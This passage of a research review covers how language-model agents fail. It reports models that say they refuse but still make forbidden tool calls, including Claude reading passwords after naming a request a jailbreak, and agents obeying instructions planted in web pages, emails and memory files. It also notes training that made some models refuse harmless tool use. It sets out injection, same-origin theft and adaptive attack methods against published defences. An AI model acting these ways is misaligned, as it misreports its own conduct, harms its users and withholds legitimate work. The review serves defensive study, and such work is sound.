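| Gupta and colleagues | Chat refusals that became forbidden calls, ordinary wording | 9.8% (Command R 7B) | 51.9% (Qwen3-14B) |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Fall in refusals from chat to tool use | 15.5 points (Gemma 4 12B) | 84.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B) |
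| Cartagena and Teixeira | Written refusals with a forbidden call, tool use encouraged | 7.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 79.3% (GPT-5.2) |
| Nawal and colleagues | Harmful calls with a written refusal | 0% (Mistral 7B) | 46.6% (Mistral Nemo 12B) |
| Takehi and colleagues | Rise in failures to refuse with image tools | 2.3 points (GPT-5.4) | 12.6 points (GLM-5V-Turbo) |

Even the two percentages for refusing and acting together are not directly comparable, because they have different denominators. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60 in writing, makes tool calls on 30, and does both on 10. Those 10 are a third of the requests on which it made tool calls, but a sixth of the requests it refused in writing.

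Earlier tests of agents varied just as much. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model refused in chat. It also reports that turning models into coding agents multiplied attack success rates by 1.6 on average.

Size does not explain the differences. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the gap for Llama 3.1 70B was less than half that of the much smaller Qwen3-14B. How readily a model uses tools explains more. In *Mind the GAP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of sessions under a neutral system prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its sessions. In sessions with at least one call, the six models were similar, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude was still safer in practice, though mainly because it used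 tools in fewer sessions.

None of the 2026 studies measured this gap in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so its size in the strongest current models is unclear.

### Inside the model

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the activations of eight open models still carried information about whether a request was harmful when tools were present. They were testing whether models act on harmful requests because they no longer recognise them as harmful once tools are present. For each model, they trained an activation probe on chat requests, then used it on requests with tools. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probe scored the harmful one higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

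In chat, the models refused even requests with fairly low harm scores, but with tools they tended to refuse only above a much higher threshold. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to repair the link. They recorded h, the list of numbers that describes a model's internal state just before it replies, and averaged it separately over harmful and harmless chat requests. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction r, and the strength of the refusal signal is r · h. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools, and in all five a weaker signal made a forbidden tool call more likely.

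They then restored the signal to its value in chat by replacing h with h + (s_chat − s_tool)r. This prevented only 13% of the forbidden calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R, so the weaker signal was not the whole problem. Restoring the signal prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made few forbidden calls to begin with. Most of the improvement came from models making no call at all. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% broke a rule.

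The two studies agree less than their summaries suggest. Both derive their main direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, though Gupta and colleagues call it a refusal direction and Rodríguez and colleagues call it a harm direction. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shifted the internal state no more along this direction than along random ones, so the weaker signal may be part of a general change in how the model handles a request with tools. Llama 3.1 70B was the only model in both studies, and its signal did not weaken significantly, although it still made forbidden calls.

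Nobody outside the companies can make these measurements on Claude or GPT-5.2, but a model's written reasoning offers some evidence. Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords, a rough method, to sort the reasoning in failed sessions, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had acknowledged the risk before acting in 222 of 254 cases. In one, it wrote that the request was a jailbreak and that it would not help bypass security. It then tried to read four passwords and access keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls and would stop the user.

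### Safety instructions

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira compared a neutral prompt with one that told the model to check whether each action was authorised and one that encouraged tool use. The table shows the share of sessions without a forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
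| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The instructions helped every model, but only Claude came close to avoiding forbidden calls altogether. The last column matters because companies often want their agents to use tools readily, and a prompt that encourages this can undo some of the model's caution. DeepSeek was an exception, probably because the encouragement somehow led it to make fewer calls.

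Safety instructions also helped in other studies, but how much depended on the model. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, they cut the share of chat refusals that became forbidden tool calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. In AgentHarm, an instruction to refuse malicious requests lowered the jailbroken GPT-4o's score from 72.7% to 9.5%, but the jailbroken Mistral Large 2's score only fell from 80.5% to 79.5%. In tests of web search retrieval by Yu and colleagues, safety instructions brought Gemma's refusal rate back up from 61% to 79% but did nothing for Mistral 7B.

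### Training models not to act

Developers could include tool calls in refusal training, so that the model learns to withhold the call as well as refuse in words. The public ToolSafety dataset offers examples for this purpose. The 2026 studies did not measure how well training on refused calls works, but Nawal and colleagues tested whether training on ordinary text refusals also teaches models to withhold harmful tool calls. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

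The training worked best on Mistral Nemo, whose rate of tool calls on harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points. The rate fell by 54.8 points for Hermes 3 and 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. All three models still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Written refusals can therefore influence actions, but the three models still made calls on roughly 28% to 51% of harmful requests. The training went wrong in the other four models. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one made noticeably fewer harmless calls, and one produced garbled output. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same settings, so better results may be possible.

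Adjusting the internal refusal signal has a similar drawback. When Gupta and colleagues strengthened it enough to remove nearly all forbidden tool calls in Llama and Mistral, they also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests. A smaller adjustment cut Mistral's forbidden calls from 27% to 17% without reducing calls on harmless requests.

### Checks and permissions

A program outside the model can inspect each tool call before running it. Permission rules specify who may use which tool and with what information. For example, they can prevent an agent working for a receptionist from opening medical records. This check does not depend on whether the model has refused in writing or recognised the harm.

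Cartagena and Teixeira ran the same tasks with and without rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results. Under the neutral system prompt, the rules reduced the share of sessions that leaked private data by 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM. The models tried to make forbidden calls about as often as before, though the test could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 points. This lack of change is unsurprising, since the models weren't told about the rules until a check rejected a call.

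The rules also flagged calls in 3.8% of sessions with legitimate requests, and in 14.2% of such sessions with DeepSeek. Some of those flags were reasonable. For example, when asked to check one setting, DeepSeek retrieved it and then requested the entire configuration file, including data it didn't need. Blocking the second call would not have hurt the user.

Permissions help less when the user is entitled to use the tool. An employee who is allowed to send email can ask an agent to send a threatening message, and a rule about who may send email will not stop it. The provider would need a safety classifier that checks the contents of the call, and it would have the same weaknesses as one that checks chat answers. Checking calls one at a time also misses harm spread across several calls, just as pointwise detection misses harm spread across fine-tuning examples. Cartagena and Teixeira cite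 an attack that assembled harmful sequences from individually harmless calls and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

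## Prompt injection in agents that read outside content

Even if an agent refuses every harmful request from its user, someone else can still use it to harm that user. Suppose a man asks his assistant to summarise his email, and a stranger's message tells the assistant to forward the man's latest bank statement to another address. If the assistant obeys, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The man's request was harmless, and he may never learn what happened.

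Refusal training does little against an injected instruction to forward a bank statement, because the user might make the same request when applying for a mortgage. Only the source of the instruction makes it harmful, so a safeguard has to establish who gave it, and language models are poorly suited to that.

### One stream of text

The agent's program joins the developer's standing instructions s, the user's request u and the fetched content d into a single sequence of tokens. The model then estimates p(w | s, u, d), the probability of each next token w given everything before it. Labels can mark where the fetched content begins and ends, but they are tokens too, and the model treats them as boundaries only because it learned to in training.

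Developers can't simply train the model to ignore the outside content it reads. A summary of an email has to depend on the email, and a message saying that lunch has moved to Thursday ought to change the calendar. The model has to judge which effects its user would want the content to have, and an attacker can look for wording that makes it judge wrongly.

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Programs send databases commands in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who types SQL into the surname box can make the database run it, which may expose or alter everything stored there. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as a value, whatever it contains.

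David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, that comparing the two attacks misleads security specialists. A database handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate, but a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training the model to prioritise instructions, or marking outside text as data, adds that distinction to a system that works only by predicting the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

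The article instead compares the language model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that the deception will sometimes work and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

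This argument applies to current models and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. But waiting for one could be risky. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but before most of those sites had adopted parameterised queries, which prevent the attacks. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults spread. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

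### From Bing Chat to a public competition

Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, when the attacker was usually someone typing into a chatbot. Microsoft opened a chat version of Bing in February 2023. Later that month, *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection.

Researchers placed instructions in web pages and had Bing Chat read them. In one demonstration, hidden text made the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing their real name. The researchers also built test applications on GPT-4, including an email assistant that a planted message could cause to forward the same message to other people, much as a computer worm spreads. They listed possible harms including theft, fraud and distorted search summaries. They reported no success rates, but the demonstrations established that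 an attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account and can instead leave text where the victim's assistant will read it.

Two years later, in March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute that measured how often attacks on agents succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping or managing medical records. Each agent had tools and a policy to follow, and an attack succeeded if it made the agent break the policy, for instance by disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment.

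The participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about one in thirty. Attacks delivered through planted content succeeded considerably more often than attacks from the user. Zou and colleagues then turned the best attacks into a test for 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

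The contestants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see how the agent reacted and try again. Someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't find out what each visiting agent did with it. But that attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on it first, so a test that allows many attempts is still a reasonable guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

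### Browsers that act for their users

The consequences of an injection depend on what the agent can access. An agent in a person's own browser may be logged in to their email, bank and employer's systems. Companies began offering browsers with such agents widely in 2025, and reports of attacks soon followed. That August, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, described an indirect prompt injection in Perplexity's Comet.

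*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of how companies document their agents, gives Perplexity's Comet one of its highest ratings for autonomy. Once started, Comet worked on its own, while ChatGPT's agent asked for approval before sensitive steps. The index found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no outside testing, although Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection.

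Ordinary browsers protect people from hostile websites with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is roughly a website, and the policy stops code from one origin from reading or changing content from another. A dubious site therefore cannot read a bank's site that is open in the next tab. The policy also applies when one page contains part of another, as when a news site shows another company's advertisement.

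An agent that reads the whole screen and types into any page can carry information across that barrier. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington examined how seven browser agents handled the barrier. In January and February 2026, they built test websites and asked each agent to summarise pages, report what was in other tabs and fill in forms. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

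| Browser agent | Reads embedded content from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages for the user | Typed when a page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
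| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows could both read another site's content and type it somewhere else, which is what an attacker needs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft only on Atlas in agent mode. In one version, a page took information from another site's content embedded in it. In the other, the embedded content took information from the page around it. The second is probably more dangerous, because many pages carry advertisements, while modern websites usually prevent other sites from embedding pages that hold secrets.

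Claude, Gemini and Comet did not follow the simple planted instructions, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try to write better ones. For those three, the study shows that a successful injection could defeat the same-origin policy, but not how hard such an injection would be. Even the test in the last column favored the attacker, because the user's prompt told the agent to do what the page said. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack.

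That objection is partly fair as a description of the evidence, but the design problem remains. The same-origin policy works however a request is phrased, while the protection in these four browsers is no stronger than the model's resistance to planted text.

The cautious designs were much less useful. Firefox's agent received only the text of the main page, and only when the user pressed a button. Only Copilot in Edge could read tabs from different sites without asking, but it could not type into a page, so an injection had no obvious way to send the information out. Claude for Chrome, the most powerful of the seven, could run its own code inside a page, including in content embedded from another site, so an attacker who took control of it could do almost anything the page allowed.

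The University of Washington said that Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers, that Perplexity declined the report, as OpenAI had, and that Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Kohlbrenner said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". Their designs change quickly, and Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study, so the table describes the products as they were in early 2026.

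*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for unwanted flows of data between sites and found that existing browser agents frequently broke the same-origin policy in ordinary use as well as under attack. When an agent copies details from one tab into a form on another, the browser has no rule for telling whether the agent is doing what its user wanted or disclosing something the user never meant to share.

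Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in January. The security company demonstrated data theft and confusion between logged-in sessions on real products. It did not name the products because the vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure.

### Planted text on live websites

By mid-2026, criminals as well as researchers were trying the technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. In both, the attackers raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would find them, and put instructions in parts of the page that people don't see.

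One site posed as documentation for programming software. It told any coding agent that fixing an error required a $3 licence key, payable to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to rank it as the genuine site.

Zscaler then sent its own test agent to the sites, running it on each of 26 models. Four of the models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did when given that reference.

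Mascellino reports no payments by agents outside Zscaler's tests, so the campaigns are evidence of intent more than of losses. The payment scam's low price still matters, because a developer who lets an agent buy what it needs might well set a spending limit above $3, and the purchase would look like part of the job. The fake DeBank site also relied partly on plain deception, so a model that ignored every instruction on the page could still have believed the page's false claims about itself.

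Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four attacks in about ten days in July, each by a different research team. In one, Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude's extension waited for the user to click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had made the click. If the user had told Claude to act without asking, it read the data without notifying them.

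This was a conventional confused deputy flaw, and Anthropic could fix it completely by checking where the click came from. It did not involve planting text for the model to misread. It is still relevant to prompt injection because an agent with the user's access can do the same damage either way, and because a company focused on how its model responds to hostile text may overlook ordinary faults in the surrounding software.

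Some agents keep notes in files between sessions, which can let an injection persist. In July 2026, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues at the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that attackers could plant instructions in these files that affected both the current session and later ones. The attack's success varied with the system, the model and the attacker's aim.

False information can do harm by the same route, even without an instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a page that impersonates a bank and displays a false telephone number. An agent might identify the page as fraudulent while reading it, but later retain the number without its source. Several of the browsers they tested mixed facts from different sites in their chat history. When they asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, it combined answers from pages they had visited throughout the experiments.

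### The developers' own rates

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures by surface. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also breaks them down by number of attempts and safeguards, and VentureBeat singled the company out for releasing such numbers. The table shows them alongside Anthropic's browser tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the table, computer use means operating a desktop by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

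| Model | Surface | How Anthropic counted | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Share of all attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Up to 200 attempts | 0% | Not needed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | One attempt | 17.8% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model never failed in the coding test but failed most of the time when operating a desktop. The coding test's constrained environment may account for much of the difference. A company that read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate a desktop.

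In browser use, Anthropic's newest safeguards outside the model reduced successful attacks more than switching to a stronger model did. The company reported in November 2025 that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards. Switching to the stronger Opus 4.5 reduced the rate to 8.0%, while keeping Sonnet and adding the newest safeguards reduced it to 1.9%. The older safeguards lowered Opus's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

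A later model, Claude Opus 5, did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on it as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic says in the model's system card that its largest agent safety improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. In a general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

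This is a large improvement, but "solved" is too strong. Zero failures in 129 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios, and attackers will look for different ones. The result also can't be compared directly with the 1.4% for Opus 4.5, which counts single attacks.

Comparing companies is harder. An earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, found attack success rates of up to 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Those two models and Opus 4.5 all date from 2025, and Google and OpenAI have replaced theirs several times since.

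### What a small rate adds up to

In the same test, Gray Swan found that a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with a hundred, 63%. If attempts were independent, those rates would be 38.2% and 99.2%. Assuming independence therefore gives a fair estimate for a few attempts but one that is much too high for many, probably because some scenarios are far harder to attack than others, as with the repeated jailbreak attempts on speech models.

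Unlike a jailbreaker, an attacker who plants instructions in a web page can spread attempts across other people's accounts, because the attack is tried again whenever someone's agent opens the page. If the page fools one agent in a thousand and 50,000 agents read it, about 50 users become victims. No single account shows anything more suspicious than one visit to a web page. A provider could notice many agents behaving oddly after reading the same page, but only by comparing activity across its customers.

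These calculations also show why a developer and a customer can interpret the same attack success rate differently. To a developer, a fall from 5.5% to 2.0% means attackers succeed less than half as often. A hospital deciding whether to let an agent read incoming email has to consider what the worst successful message could do, which depends much more on the agent's permissions than on the rate.

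### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Most developers began by training the model to resist injections. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI taught a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything that arrives through a tool. They trained it on examples where these sources conflict and rewarded it for following the higher-ranked one. Other methods mark outside text to help the model recognise it, or use a separate classifier to check for injections before the model reads them.

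These methods barely reduce the agent's usefulness, since it keeps all its abilities, and the falling attack success rates for recent models suggest that they help. But researchers have often tested them against attacks that the methods were designed to stop. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found rates near zero.

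David C warns against filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Monitoring is more promising, since an attacker usually needs several attempts to refine an injection, and a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. David C also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

Developers can require the user to approve each sensitive step as a last resort. This interrupted some of the simple attacks that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried, but they cite older research showing that people overlook warnings and grow careless when asked too often. An agent that needed approval for everything would also save its user little work.

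### CaMeL and the limits of planning ahead

Developers can instead assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the consequences. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading something from another party should have no more power than that party. An assistant reading email from strangers would have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't control. The rule is easy to apply to a program that only sorts email, but much harder to apply to an assistant that people want because it reads their email and acts on it.

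*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a way to keep some of that usefulness. Their system, CaMeL, builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that can plan but never reads outside content and another that reads outside content but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the quarterly accounts to the bookkeeper whose address is in Priya's last email. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, has the reading model pick out an address, fetches the accounts and sends them to that address. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the reading model can't act on it because it has no tools, and the program contains no step that deletes anything.

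Even with two models, someone who had tampered with the email could replace the bookkeeper's address with their own, and the program would send them the accounts. CaMeL therefore tags every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the tags with a written policy. For example, it might find that the accounts are confidential, that the address came from an untrusted email and that the address's owner isn't allowed to see them, and so block the message or ask the user.

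The planning step restores something like the parameterised query. The plan depends only on the user's request, so changing the outside content cannot add a step to it. The content can still supply values and affect which of the alternatives already in the plan is carried out, such as sending a reminder only if an invoice is overdue. The tags and policies limit what an attacker can do with that remaining influence.

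CaMeL's guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is, which training cannot ensure. But it depends on someone writing the right policies, and it doesn't cover whether the content is true. If an attacker fills a web page with lies and the user asks for a summary, CaMeL will return a summary that repeats them. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that information can leak indirectly, for example through whether a program carries out a step.

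On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. That may be acceptable for a bank or a hospital. The loss varies by task, however, because some tasks can't be planned without reading the content. "Do what my manager asks in her email" is a sensible request to a human assistant, but the agent would have to take its instructions from the email.

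Almost every step of browsing depends on what the agent finds on the page. An agent booking a train doesn't know which buttons a website will show until it opens the page, so a planner that can't see the page can write only a very vague program. Privacy Guides' *Trail of Bits Exposes Vulnerabilities in Agentic Browsers, Compares to Cross-Site Scripting* (2026) nevertheless lists separating planning from reading among the remedies for browsers, along with extending the same-origin policy to agents.

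The second remedy suits browsing better, because it lets the agent read the page and restricts where the information can go. Wang and colleagues built a version called SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. They report that it enforced the policy effectively, preserved the agent's usefulness and slowed it only a little. A related mechanism in Google's Chrome tries to confine the agent to sites relevant to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. Anthropic's extension blocks some kinds of site, including banks. This protects the user's money on those sites, but it also means the agent can't pay bills there.

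## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares six cases: open and covert attacks on fine-tuning services, and attacks through images, speech, tool calls and outside content. The newest figure comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often the company's Gemini 4 Argon followed planted instructions.

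| Surface | Opened | First public attack | What the attacker controls | Safeguard bypassed | Defenders' reply | Latest measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, open attack | August 2023 | October 2023 | Training data | Refusal training | Data screening, tests of finished models, closure of OpenAI's service | Harmfulness score of at most 0.06 before training, near 1 after (2025) |
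| Fine-tuning, covert attack | August 2024, for GPT-4o | June 2024, by invited testers | Training data and a private form of writing | Data screening, output filters | Activation probes and auditing agents, still in research | An auditor missed 44% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate (October 2025) |
| Images | September 2023 | June 2023, on open models | A picture | Refusal training, text filters | Safety training on images, filters that read picture and words together | GPT-4o: 1% of typed requests, up to 83% through images. Claude Sonnet 4.5: up to 32% through images (October 2026) |
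| Speech | Mid-2024, limited trial | May 2024 | A recording | Refusal training | Checks on transcripts and on live speech | GPT-4o: about 2% for control recordings, 16% with altered delivery (2026) |
| Tool calls | June 2023 | December 2023 | A request to a model that has tools | Refusal training | Safety instructions, permission rules | In five open models, 10% to 52% of chat refusals became forbidden calls (2026) |
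| Outside content | February 2023 | February 2023 | Text that an agent reads | Training to rank instructions, injection filters | Training against automated attackers, limits on permissions | Gemini 4 Argon obeyed in 34 of 100 scenarios, with no text-chat baseline (November 2026) |

The last column mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank the surfaces.

Developers often had warning, because researchers published attacks using covert fine-tuning, images and speech before the general public could use those features. OpenAI tested for some of these problems before launching image and voice input, and its early safeguards handled the most obvious attacks. But developers did not always have a remedy ready, even for attacks that were found early.

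### Missing training, misplaced checks and new powers

Mismatched generalisation is the best-known explanation for such failures. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) extended it from text models to models that read images. If this explanation is right, a model should refuse a typed request but comply when the same request arrives in an unfamiliar form. It should also stop complying once developers train it on that form.

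Images fit this prediction fairly well. Harmful requests written plainly in a picture almost never work on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because developers trained their models on screenshots. Disguised text still works on GPT-4o, however. Pictures with specially tuned pixels fit less well, since they seem to exploit peculiarities of one model's weights.

Models refuse plain harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but they often miss risks that depend on who is speaking or where. A question about mixing drinks, for example, might need a different answer if the speaker sounds like a child. In *VoxSafeBench*, leading models could usually identify such a cue when asked about it, and they responded properly when it was written down, but they often answered as usual when they could only hear it. This is close to what mismatched generalisation predicts, because the models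 had the relevant ability but did not apply it to safety.

Tool calls also fit this idea if it covers unfamiliar outputs as well as unfamiliar inputs. When open models had tools, they still represented harmful requests as harmful internally, but they refused less often. Training on written refusals reduced but did not eliminate harmful tool calls in some of these models, as expected if the training carried over only partly from text to actions.

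Gaps in safety training don't explain the fine-tuning attacks well. In the early attacks, the test requests were in plain English and the original model refused nearly all of them, so its safety training had covered them. The attacker then trained the refusals away. Covert fine-tuning seems to fit the explanation better because it uses a form of writing that no safety training had included, but GPT-4 still refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests after it learned this form of writing without any harmful training.

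Prompt injection fits mismatched generalisation worst. Kurakin and colleagues planted instructions for actions that were harmless but unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the task was to book a tutoring session. More training on harmful requests would not help here, because the model should ignore the instruction because of who wrote it. Mismatched generalisation would explain every successful attack if it included cases where training on whom to obey had not covered a particular wording. Competing objectives, the other cause that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, fits better, since training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions and a planted instruction often looks like one.

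Another explanation is that developers put their checks in the wrong place. Covert fine-tuning is the clearest case, since the harm can lie in a pattern across the training set. Davies and colleagues showed that checking one example at a time cannot reliably detect such a pattern. A filter on typed text does not check images, and a test that scores only a model's words will miss a harmful tool call in the same reply.

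If placement is the problem, moving the check should help even if the model stays the same. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it stopped all 15,000 attacks made against it. However, detecting a known password is much easier for software than recognising dangerous advice.

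Some checks failed even though they were in the right place. In 2023 OpenAI screened customers' training data, a sensible place to look for openly harmful examples, but the screening was lax. Injection filters scan the text that contains the attack and still miss it.

Fine-tuning and outside content are easier to explain by the new powers they give an attacker. Fine-tuning lets a customer change the model's weights, and outside content lets a stranger put text in front of someone else's assistant. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". The remedy is then to restrict what the attacker or the agent can do. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service will remove a power that years of screening had failed to make safe,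 although the company attributed the decision to falling demand.

Giving a model tools increases the damage it can do when it fails to refuse, but users still attack it with ordinary requests, as they do in chat.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong simply because its testers used old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences of four kinds: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden tests that an attacker supposedly would not know about.

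For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed. Usually a program generated an attack and used the result to revise its next attempt. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

Two defences that help the model keep to the user's task let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still let through 71% of attacks. MELON, which relies on a hidden test, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew about it.

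On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They also followed each defence's original test, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 protected a fine-tuning service, and none worked like CaMeL, which limits what an agent can do after an attack on its model succeeds. The study is strong evidence that testing against a fixed list of attacks can give a false sense of security. It does not show that every defence will fail, and Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

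The study also suggested how to train better defences. In image recognition, adversarial training had given real protection only when new attacks were generated during training. OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model trained at the same time as several defending models. The attacker earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and a defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its task. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

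GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition that had not been part of its training. The human attacks saved from that competition all failed. On harder sets of attacks held back from training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These are good results, but GPT-Red had also supplied training data for GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

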